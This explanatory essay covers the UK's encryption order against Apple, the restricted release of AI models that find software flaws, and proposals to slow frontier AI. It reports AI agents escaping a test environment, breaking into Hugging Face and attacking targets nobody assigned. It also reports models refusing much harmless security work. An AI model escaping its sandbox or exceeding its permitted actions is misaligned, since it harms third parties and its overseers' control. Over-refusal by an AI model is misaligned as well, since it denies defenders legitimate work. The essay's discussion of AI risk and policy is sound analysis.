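Governments still want access to encrypted messages and files, but they now tend to seek it from the companies that hold them. In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, served Apple with a "technical capability notice", an order that can require a company to help the authorities read its customers' data. The order concerned iCloud, Apple's online storage service, where customers could turn on Advanced Data Protection to encrypt their backups so that even Apple can't read them. After news of the order leaked that February, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain.

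The Home Office argued that it needed access to Apple users' data worldwide to fight terrorism and child abuse, according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* (2025). Technology companies and security experts replied that criminals and hostile states would exploit any weakness, and that the police had other ways to investigate. Tulsi Gabbard, the American intelligence chief, said access to Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation".

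Britain withdrew the demand after the American objections, then issued another that covered only users in Britain. Apple challenged it before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* (Singh, August 2026) summarises the two positions. Apple argued that any means of access would weaken security for all its users. The government replied that the law contained strict safeguards and that it could protect both privacy and public safety.

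On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the order existed, which the government had until then refused to do. The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* reports that the tribunal ruled the government had not shown that revealing this would damage national security. A spokesperson responded that Apple had lawfully helped the police and intelligence agencies pursue criminals for years. Apple has said that it has "never built a backdoor or master key" and never will, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the order is lawful, and TechRadar expects a final hearing in 2027.

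The history of export controls only partly supports Apple's position. A 40-bit key was weak against everyone, whereas a company could in principle keep its encryption strong and give the authorities a separate way in. The danger would then come from theft or misuse of that access, and from mistakes in the code that provided it. FREAK and DROWN are good evidence about the risk of mistakes, because programmers mishandled the extra modes the export rules had led them to add. They are weaker evidence about how long the damage would last, because Apple runs iCloud itself and could remove a means of access far more easily than millions of separate administrators could remove the export modes.

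The order has already reduced protection in Britain, before any court has decided whether it is lawful. Without Advanced Data Protection, Apple can read many of its customers' backups and hand them over when the law requires it. The government may therefore have gained much of the access it wanted without Apple building anything new. iMessage messages and FaceTime calls are still end-to-end encrypted in Britain.

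## Limited release of AI models that can find software flaws

In 2026 AI models became so good at finding flaws in software that their developers hesitated to release them. The same model can help defenders repair flaws and attackers exploit them. The American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI decided to give selected defenders access first. The encryption controls had denied strong protection to most foreign customers, whereas limited release is meant to let defenders start repairs before attackers can use the models. If it succeeds, the window of vulnerability opens later and closes no later than it otherwise would have.

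### A window for every flaw

Computer security specialists use "window of vulnerability" in a narrower sense than Reynolds did. Each flaw has its own window, which runs from its discovery until users have installed the repair. Before they can install it, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, tell the people who maintain the software, and write and test the repair. The window closes for each owner of an affected machine when they install the repair, so it stays open for those who never update.

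The danger during that time depends on who knows about the flaw. If only the maintainers have found it, nobody can attack through it yet. The danger begins when an attacker finds it too, or soon after the maintainers publish the repair, because attackers can learn from the repair what is wrong with the older version that many people are still running.

Many software flaws used to stay hidden for years because few people had the skill to find them. A model that finds thousands in a few weeks opens thousands of windows of vulnerability at once. Finding these flaws makes people safer only if the repairs reach them before an attacker with a similar model does.

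### Anthropic's limited release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

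Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access at the launch, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could search for flaws in their own programs and in open-source ones, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said the purpose was to give defenders "a head start".

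Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company added about 150 organisations to the project from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. The same month, Anthropic released a successor model in two versions: Claude Fable 5 for the public, with safeguards that block risky security work, and Mythos 5 for a small group of partners.

That summer the American government issued an export control directive suspending all access to both versions. It later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

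Access has since widened a good deal. On 6 October Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program to applications for Mythos-class models, and individuals can now apply as well as organisations. Applicants must prove their identity and describe their security work, and Anthropic normally keeps their data to monitor for misuse.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers, Blue and Red. It argued in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that attackers would soon use AI at far greater speed and scale. Red customers received GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders had faced high refusal rates because models often can't distinguish a defender's question from an attacker's.

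A few days earlier, OpenAI had slowed the development of its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, because it was worried about the model's hacking abilities. It began releasing Astra in September. The public version refused advanced security requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would have access to the full abilities. In November it introduced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI claims this model beats Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

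The table gives the main terms of both programmes, drawing on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* and Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

| Programme and tier | Who can get it | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including volunteer maintainers | Checking flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks |
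| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised test attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each, after a review with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Most approved defenders | Finding flaws, reviewing code, checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved partners | Flaw research and security testing with specially trained models |

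In April Anthropic withheld the whole model, including its uses in medicine and ordinary programming. OpenAI withheld one set of abilities and sold the rest, and Anthropic has done much the same since it released Fable. This second approach loses fewer benefits, but it relies on software to recognise dangerous requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 60 per cent fewer security blocks than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. If Anthropic is right, and if users made similar requests of both versions, more than half of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work.

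### What the models can do

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested the security skills of AI models since 2023. In its simpler tests, a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Until April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks, which usually require at least ten years of experience. Mythos Preview succeeded on these tasks 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

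A real attack requires many such steps in a row, so AISI also builds simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

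In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better on the company network, since luck alone could easily explain a rise from three successes to six. Finishing Cooling Tower at all is better evidence of progress.

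These simulations are easier than many real targets because no staff try to stop the intruder and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say how well the model would do against a well-defended network. The finding is worrying mainly for small organisations, which are less likely to have anyone watching for intruders.

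Some people think Anthropic exaggerated the danger. According to Epoch AI, a research group, they argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. The comparison weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was unique, but it is less informative about what would happen if anyone could use such a model freely, because OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on its own computers and can refuse requests or ban users.

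### How long the lead lasts

Anyone can download, run and alter an "open-weight" model, so its developer can't control who uses it. Users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The time that open-weight models take to catch up with restricted ones is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the head start that limited release provides.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 of the short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before. On the company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro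 did worse there than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders, so the range of 4 to 7 months slightly understates its lag.

Counting from 7 April, a lag of that length would have brought an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. But AISI warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will reproduce the sudden improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring. The next strong candidate, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that it still performed "significantly below" the latest leading models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies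 would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

The lead could also end early if a thief steals a model or a hostile government trains one in secret. Restricting which customers get access doesn't prevent the models from causing trouble without an outside attacker. Over the summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of a major online code repository.

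### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Within about a month, Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 400 of them, and the security company Palo Alto Networks released five times its usual number of repairs in one batch, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*. Anthropic supplied these figures, and the largest one counts flaws found. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws.

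Customers used Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests fixes, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, CyberScoop reported. At the time, the product ran on Opus 4.8, a publicly available model. So a good part of the protective work did not depend on the restricted model, and wider use of public models could have started it sooner.

Whether a head start is long enough depends on how it compares with the whole repair process. Let *R* be the number of days from the defenders' first access until users have installed the repair, *H* the head start, and *e* the time attackers need to find and exploit the flaw once they have a similar model. Users are then exposed for

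R − H − e

days, or not at all if the result is zero or less. The table takes the worst case, in which *e* is zero, and uses invented but plausible repair times. Four months is about 120 days and seven months about 210.

| Software | Search + repair + installation | Exposed with no head start | With 4 months | With 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 30 + 30 + 14 = 74 days | 74 days | None | None |
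| Hospital equipment | 30 + 30 + 120 = 180 days | 180 days | 60 days | None |
| Volunteer-run code inside other products | 60 + 60 + 120 = 240 days | 240 days | 120 days | 30 days |

Even the shorter head start gives the browser 46 more days than it needs. The hospital needs nearly all of the longer one. The volunteers' code needs more time than either head start provides, partly because every company that uses it has to update its own product.

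The table doesn't account for what attackers can learn about a flaw from its published repair. Suppose the hospital's supplier publishes the repair on day 60 and attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The equipment is exposed from day 90 until the hospital installs the repair on day 180. Installing the repair within a month of publication would eliminate those 90 days of exposure, but a longer head start would not shorten them. The browser is safe either way because its users install the repair in two weeks.

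A large backlog of flaws may take longer to repair than a head start allows. Suppose a company finds 400 serious flaws, as Cloudflare did, and can repair 50 a month, so that it needs eight months to finish. If attackers had the model from the first day, the flaws would remain open for a combined 1,600 months (an average of 200 open flaws over eight months). If the company got the model four months before attackers did, 200 flaws would remain when they caught up, and the combined exposure would fall to 400 months. With a seven-month head start, it would fall to 25. A head start long enough to repair only half of the flaws thus removes three-quarters of the exposure, and more of the danger if the company repairs the worst flaws first.

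That probably overestimates the number of break-ins prevented. An attacker may need only one flaw, and is nearly as likely to find one among 200 unrepaired flaws as among 400. Each of the last repairs therefore matters much more than an earlier one, and the last repairs are the most likely to be delayed.

### Defenders left outside

Only about 200 partners had access at first, but Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular complained that everyone else was "still outside the club". Axios argued in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that AI companies now help to decide which defenders can compete.

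A limited release does not necessarily leave outsiders exposed for longer than a general release would. A small software company might need five months with a powerful model to find and repair its flaws. If the developer releases the model to everyone, attackers start on the same day as the company, which is exposed for up to five months. If the developer restricts the model and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months later, attackers and the company both get access then. The exposure still lasts up to five months but starts four months later.

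Outsiders lose when attackers get the capability before they do. If thieves obtain the model in month two and the small company has to wait until month six, the company finishes its repairs in month eleven and is exposed for nine months. Some security researchers say a milder form of this is already happening. They told TechCrunch that limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Defenders can download the same models, so the complaint is stronger when attackers have something better than the public downloads.

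Anthropic did not accept individual applications from volunteer maintainers for Mythos-class access until 6 October, almost exactly six months after the launch for the first partners. By AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag, one of equal capability might have arrived before then. Kimi K3's results suggest that none had, either because the volunteers were lucky or because the lag is longer for this generation of models.

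Defenders in other countries also worry about losing these models. The summer's suspension cut off their access for reasons beyond their control, and Anthropic's announcement of its return mentioned only American organisations. The American government is still involved in every Specialized Access review. A foreign electricity company that builds its defence around such a model could suddenly lose it, while attackers with an open-weight model would keep theirs.

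Most small organisations don't write the software they depend on, and they benefit when Microsoft or Apple repairs it, but they have to install the repairs. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), Sherlock warns that repairs will arrive faster than companies can schedule them and end up as "a giant backlog full of good intentions". A clinic that can install 20 repairs a month and receives 100 falls behind by 80 every month, and attackers can use each published repair it hasn't installed as a hint. This harm comes from the pace of discovery, which a general release would probably increase because more people would be searching for flaws.

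### The developers' reply

Both companies answer that outsiders can have the results without access to the model. In August Anthropic let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask the model to write an attack. OpenAI similarly builds its models into products that defenders already use, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

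This is a sensible but imperfect way to separate protection from danger. Attackers can also use a list of flaws, so it matters that customers scan only code they own. The list helps volunteers less than businesses, which can pay people to work through it.

The companies have offered volunteers money and labour too. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Credits pay for searching for flaws, which has become the easy part. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project looks better suited to the bottleneck. TestingCatalog reported that more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, signed up at the start, and that engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits confirm the flaws, discard duplicates and write repairs before the maintainers see them.

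TechCrunch reported that OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, and preparing repairs for 948 potential problems. That is roughly $1,270 per problem, which is cheap for a large company but too expensive for a volunteer without a sponsor. CyberScoop instead described them as 948 vulnerabilities for which the model had developed attacks, and reported that the software's owners had repaired them all. The difference matters because a potential problem may turn out to be harmless. Prices are falling, and Mythos 5.2 costs about a third of what Anthropic planned to charge partners for Mythos Preview after their free credits ran out.

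### Each new model reopens the search

Software can still have dangerous flaws after its maintainers have repaired everything a particular model can find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic throughout 2026. The Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", but also that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox. Few programs had received as much attention, so neglected ones are probably in a much worse state.

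Defenders therefore need a new head start with each important advance, and the advances come quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that AI security capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The company with 400 flaws needs eight months to repair what one model has found. If a stronger model finds another 400 after five months, the company will still have 150 old flaws to repair, and the same staff will need eleven more months to clear all 550.

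## Proposals to slow frontier AI

Limited release restricts who can use a powerful AI model after a company has built it, while other proposals would slow the development of such models. Proposals to slow development are an unusual test of the window argument because advanced AI could be both the greatest danger and the best protection against other dangers.

### What the proposals would restrict

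*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't stop quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would agree on safety rules that independent experts would audit. The letter did not call for a halt to AI development in general, and it urged researchers to make existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. More than 27,000 people, including researchers and business people, had signed by early May, but the companies went on to train more powerful models.

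In October 2025 the same institute went much further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, over 50,000 people endorsed the proposal, which set no end date. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

By the summer of 2026, many of the companies' own employees were worried. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on their statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The employees wanted these tools because each company and country was under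 pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the online code repository. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, later said that developers might have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Like Reynolds, Altman worried about the gap between danger and protection, but he wanted to narrow it by delaying the danger.

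In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

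*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this on 30 November with an outline for legislation. Its most specific measure is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Amodei wants to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better models without human involvement. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and postponed the main training of its next model from November to January.

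A bill from two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What it would leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Existing models and other AI research |
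| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence, until scientists and the public agree | Less capable AI |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Everything, while governments develop ways to slow it |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence for ever, and advanced AI until federal rules exist | Existing models, and AI that the law does not count as advanced |
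| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Using a new model to improve its successors, for 60 to 90 days | Training, and all other uses of the new model |

### How much time they would gain

The length of a restriction does not reliably indicate how long it delays dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated such delays with a forecasting model built by his research group, the AI Futures Project. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, because the waits add up over successive models. Anthropic's 14-day period would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it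 throughout.

In the same model, the six-week postponement of Anthropic's training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short because the company's researchers keep working during the postponement.

These figures are the middle values of very wide ranges, but they suggest that Amodei's main legislative measure would gain much less than the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September. He also wants regulators to block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities, which could add more time. Two of Lifland's colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, object that nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous a model will be, so companies might carry on as before with official approval.

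### The case against waiting

The window argument against delay treats advanced AI as a protective technology. If a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent wars, detect new diseases and design defences against weapons that no person could counter, each year of delay prolongs exposure to those dangers. This is a stronger argument than Reynolds's about nanotechnology because delaying AI could lengthen many windows of vulnerability at once, whereas the protection Reynolds discussed was mostly against the dangers of nanotechnology itself.

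*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) extends the argument to deaths from ordinary causes. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon, but may also die before the operation.

His first calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If the technology succeeds, he assumes, they will face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, people can expect to live longer by going ahead if

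(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent. The figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. If each year counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, the acceptable risk falls to 44 per cent.

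Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls while people wait. The table gives the best delay for a few of the cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated without discounting later years.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
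| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The pattern follows from the rule that people should wait as long as another year of safety work would save more lives than ordinary deaths would take in that year. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19 per cent; if it halves the risk every year, until the risk falls to about 3 per cent.

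In some cases, then, the model supports waiting. Someone who thinks the risk is 50 per cent and safety research is moderately productive should want to wait more than nine years, which is longer than most proposed pauses. The longest waits come when safety research is slow but still useful. If it achieves almost nothing, waiting has no purpose unless the risk is so high that people should never build superintelligence.

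Bostrom's preferred strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause before deploying the system widely. He expects safety research to be much more productive once scientists can study the actual system, with progress fastest in the first weeks or months and still fairly fast for about another year. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. He would end the pause based on test results rather than on a fixed date, so that its length could depend on what researchers discover.

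A pause would be hardest to keep at that stage. Rival companies would know the system was possible, thieves would have something to steal, and the developers would have to contain a system they did not yet trust. Bostrom expects that nearly finished systems could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, and he gives this as a reason to keep the pause short.

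### Whose lives count

Bostrom considers only people who are already alive and leaves the effect on future generations for another paper. Anyone who also counts future people will see much less harm in a delay.

Bostrom mentions a model by Binder (2021) that weighs the danger of AI against the danger of other existential catastrophes. In that model, the right time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as another year of background risk would lower it. If AI carries a 10 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, and other existential catastrophes have a probability of 0.1 per cent a year, the model implies waiting about 22 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent. With the same assumptions about AI risk and the pace of safety research, Bostrom's calculation for people alive today favours launching immediately,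 because 10 per cent is already below his threshold of 19 per cent.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. A safety technique that makes the gamble look better may therefore persuade such people to take it sooner.

Even for existing people, the calculation gives the same average life expectancy for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97 per cent of humanity, with very long lives for the survivors. Few people would accept the second option, so average life expectancy is a doubtful basis for a decision that some people would impose on everyone else.

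The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the 2023 letter, calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). He is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he is 65, so he is one of the people whose interests *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about. In the online discussion of the paper, a defender replies that concern for existing people can be one part of a more plausible ethical view, and that each part is worth working out separately. The defender accepts that people also care about their children's future, which favours a longer wait, but notes that they care about their ageing parents too.

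That defence is fair, but it limits the paper's numbers to a narrower question than whether governments should slow AI down.

### The case for delay

Supporters of a slowdown think AI is a larger danger than those it might remove. If they are right, a safer transition is worth a few more years of the old dangers, provided people use the time well.

Amodei thought the 2023 proposal failed on that last point. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so studying them to prevent such behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time operating more carefully,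 aligning models with human values, understanding what happens inside them and testing them for longer.

Amodei and Bostrom both think a pause is most useful when researchers can study a system close to the dangerous one, but they disagree about whether that moment has come. Amodei points to the Hugging Face break-in, in which a large group of agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take control of computers across the whole internet.

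Others doubt that a year or two is enough. Lifland does not believe researchers are that close to knowing how to make superintelligence safe, and he wants many years of slowdown. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that careful work solves most of the problems with today's models, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. None of them has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk, and it may not be possible to measure this before the dangerous system exists.

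### When a two-year delay is worthwhile

The break-even formula for transition risk can still show how much safety research would have to achieve. It gives the highest risk that AI could carry after a two-year delay for the delay to be worthwhile. The first two rows of the table count only existential catastrophes and assume that successful AI would end all other existential risks. The third row uses Bostrom's figures for the deaths of people now alive and includes the value of the two years they live while waiting.

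| What people are exposed to while they wait | AI risk now 2% | AI risk now 10% | AI risk now 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other existential catastrophes, 0.1% a year | 1.8% | 9.8% | 29.9% |
| Other existential catastrophes, 1% a year | 0.02% | 8.2% | 28.6% |
| All causes of death, 2.5% a year | No reduction is enough | 5.5% | 26.6% |

In the middle column, a two-year delay is worthwhile on every line if the work done in that time would halve the risk to 5 per cent, but only on the first line if it would cut the risk to 9 per cent. For a one-year delay to be worthwhile, safety research would have to bring the risk down only to 9.9, 9.1 or 7.8 per cent, depending on the line.

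People who think AI carries a 30 per cent risk should favour the delay even if research makes only modest progress, because a reduction to 26 per cent is enough on all three lines. The window argument is a good one for people who put the risk at 2 per cent, because they should favour the delay only if other existential catastrophes are rare and they give little weight to ordinary deaths.

The first line is the most relevant to the claim that delay prolongs exposure to other catastrophes. At 0.1 per cent a year, about the rate Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for the present, that claim is a weak argument against a short delay. Two years of exposure add about 0.2 percentage points of risk, which even slight progress in AI safety would offset. To make a strong case against a two-year delay, opponents have to show that the background danger is far higher or that safety research would achieve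 almost nothing in that time, or rely on the ordinary deaths that medical advances might prevent.

Opponents of a slowdown could also argue that AI would shorten other windows of vulnerability long before anyone built superintelligence. For example, a model that sped up vaccine design by a few years would protect people from disease. The calculation leaves out both this benefit and the risk that the same model might help someone design a disease.

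### Stored computing power

A common objection to a pause in training is that less visible progress would continue, as factories kept making chips and researchers kept finding more efficient ways to train models. When the pause ended, a company could immediately use the accumulated chips and methods to train a much more capable model. Capabilities that would otherwise have arrived gradually would then arrive all at once.

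Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run quadruples every year, and training stops for twelve months. If that growth continues during the pause, companies can train a model with four times the computing power as soon as it ends. A dangerous capability that would have appeared in the eighth month arrives about four months late, and one that would have appeared six months after the pause arrives on time.

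In this example the pause is still not harmful by itself. It delays some dangers by up to a year and doesn't change when later ones arrive, so if protective research continues at its old pace, no window becomes longer. The pause would make things worse only if the jump that follows added danger of its own, or if the lack of new models hindered protective research. Both could happen. People learn about a technology's faults from its milder versions, so a company that skips three versions loses three chances to discover that something is wrong. Safety researchers would spend the year studying older models, which might behave differently from the next one.

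The size of the jump is less clear. Companies buy chips because they expect to sell access to better models, and a long pause would give investors a reason to spend less. Developers also learn how to train large models partly by training smaller ones. Since companies increasingly use their newest models to write code and do research, stopping new models would also slow the search for better methods. These effects are probably weak over a few weeks and stronger over several years. This fits Lifland's estimate that postponing Anthropic's training run by six weeks would cause almost no lasting delay.

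The design of a restriction can also reduce the jump. Governments could raise the permitted size of a training run in steps after a pause, so that companies would have to release and test the intermediate models. Lifland favours limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research and development, which would slow the search for better methods as well as the training. The objection applies more strongly to the 2023 letter, whose signatories wanted to track large stocks of computing power but did not ask anyone to stop adding to them. Amodei's waiting period largely avoids the objection because training never stops, and the wait applies again to each major new model.

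### If only some developers slow down

Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian governments would build advanced AI first. He adds that carefully built AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against malicious or carelessly built ones. Reynolds objected to a ban on nanotechnology for much the same reason, since he expected only honest laboratories to obey it.

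According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A waiting period that delays American companies by two to five months fits within that lead, but a delay of a year or two would use it up. The United States therefore could not take as much time as Amodei considers valuable without giving up its advantage, unless it also slowed its rivals. He proposes slowing them by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by protecting models from theft.

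Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short American lead. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would expose the United States to some risk during the talks, though the country would not necessarily lose its lead in a few months.

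How much protection a country's lead in AI provides depends on the danger. A better model gives a defender a real advantage against an attacker who misuses AI. But if developers build a system they can't control, it makes little difference which country they are in, and a race to stay ahead makes that mistake more likely.

An agreement would also have to be verifiable. The ban on biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it for years. Amodei calls his embedded evaluators the key step because they could see how a company trains its models as well as what it publishes. Anthropic has begun to admit them, but no such arrangement yet covers Chinese companies.

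### Protective uses of existing models

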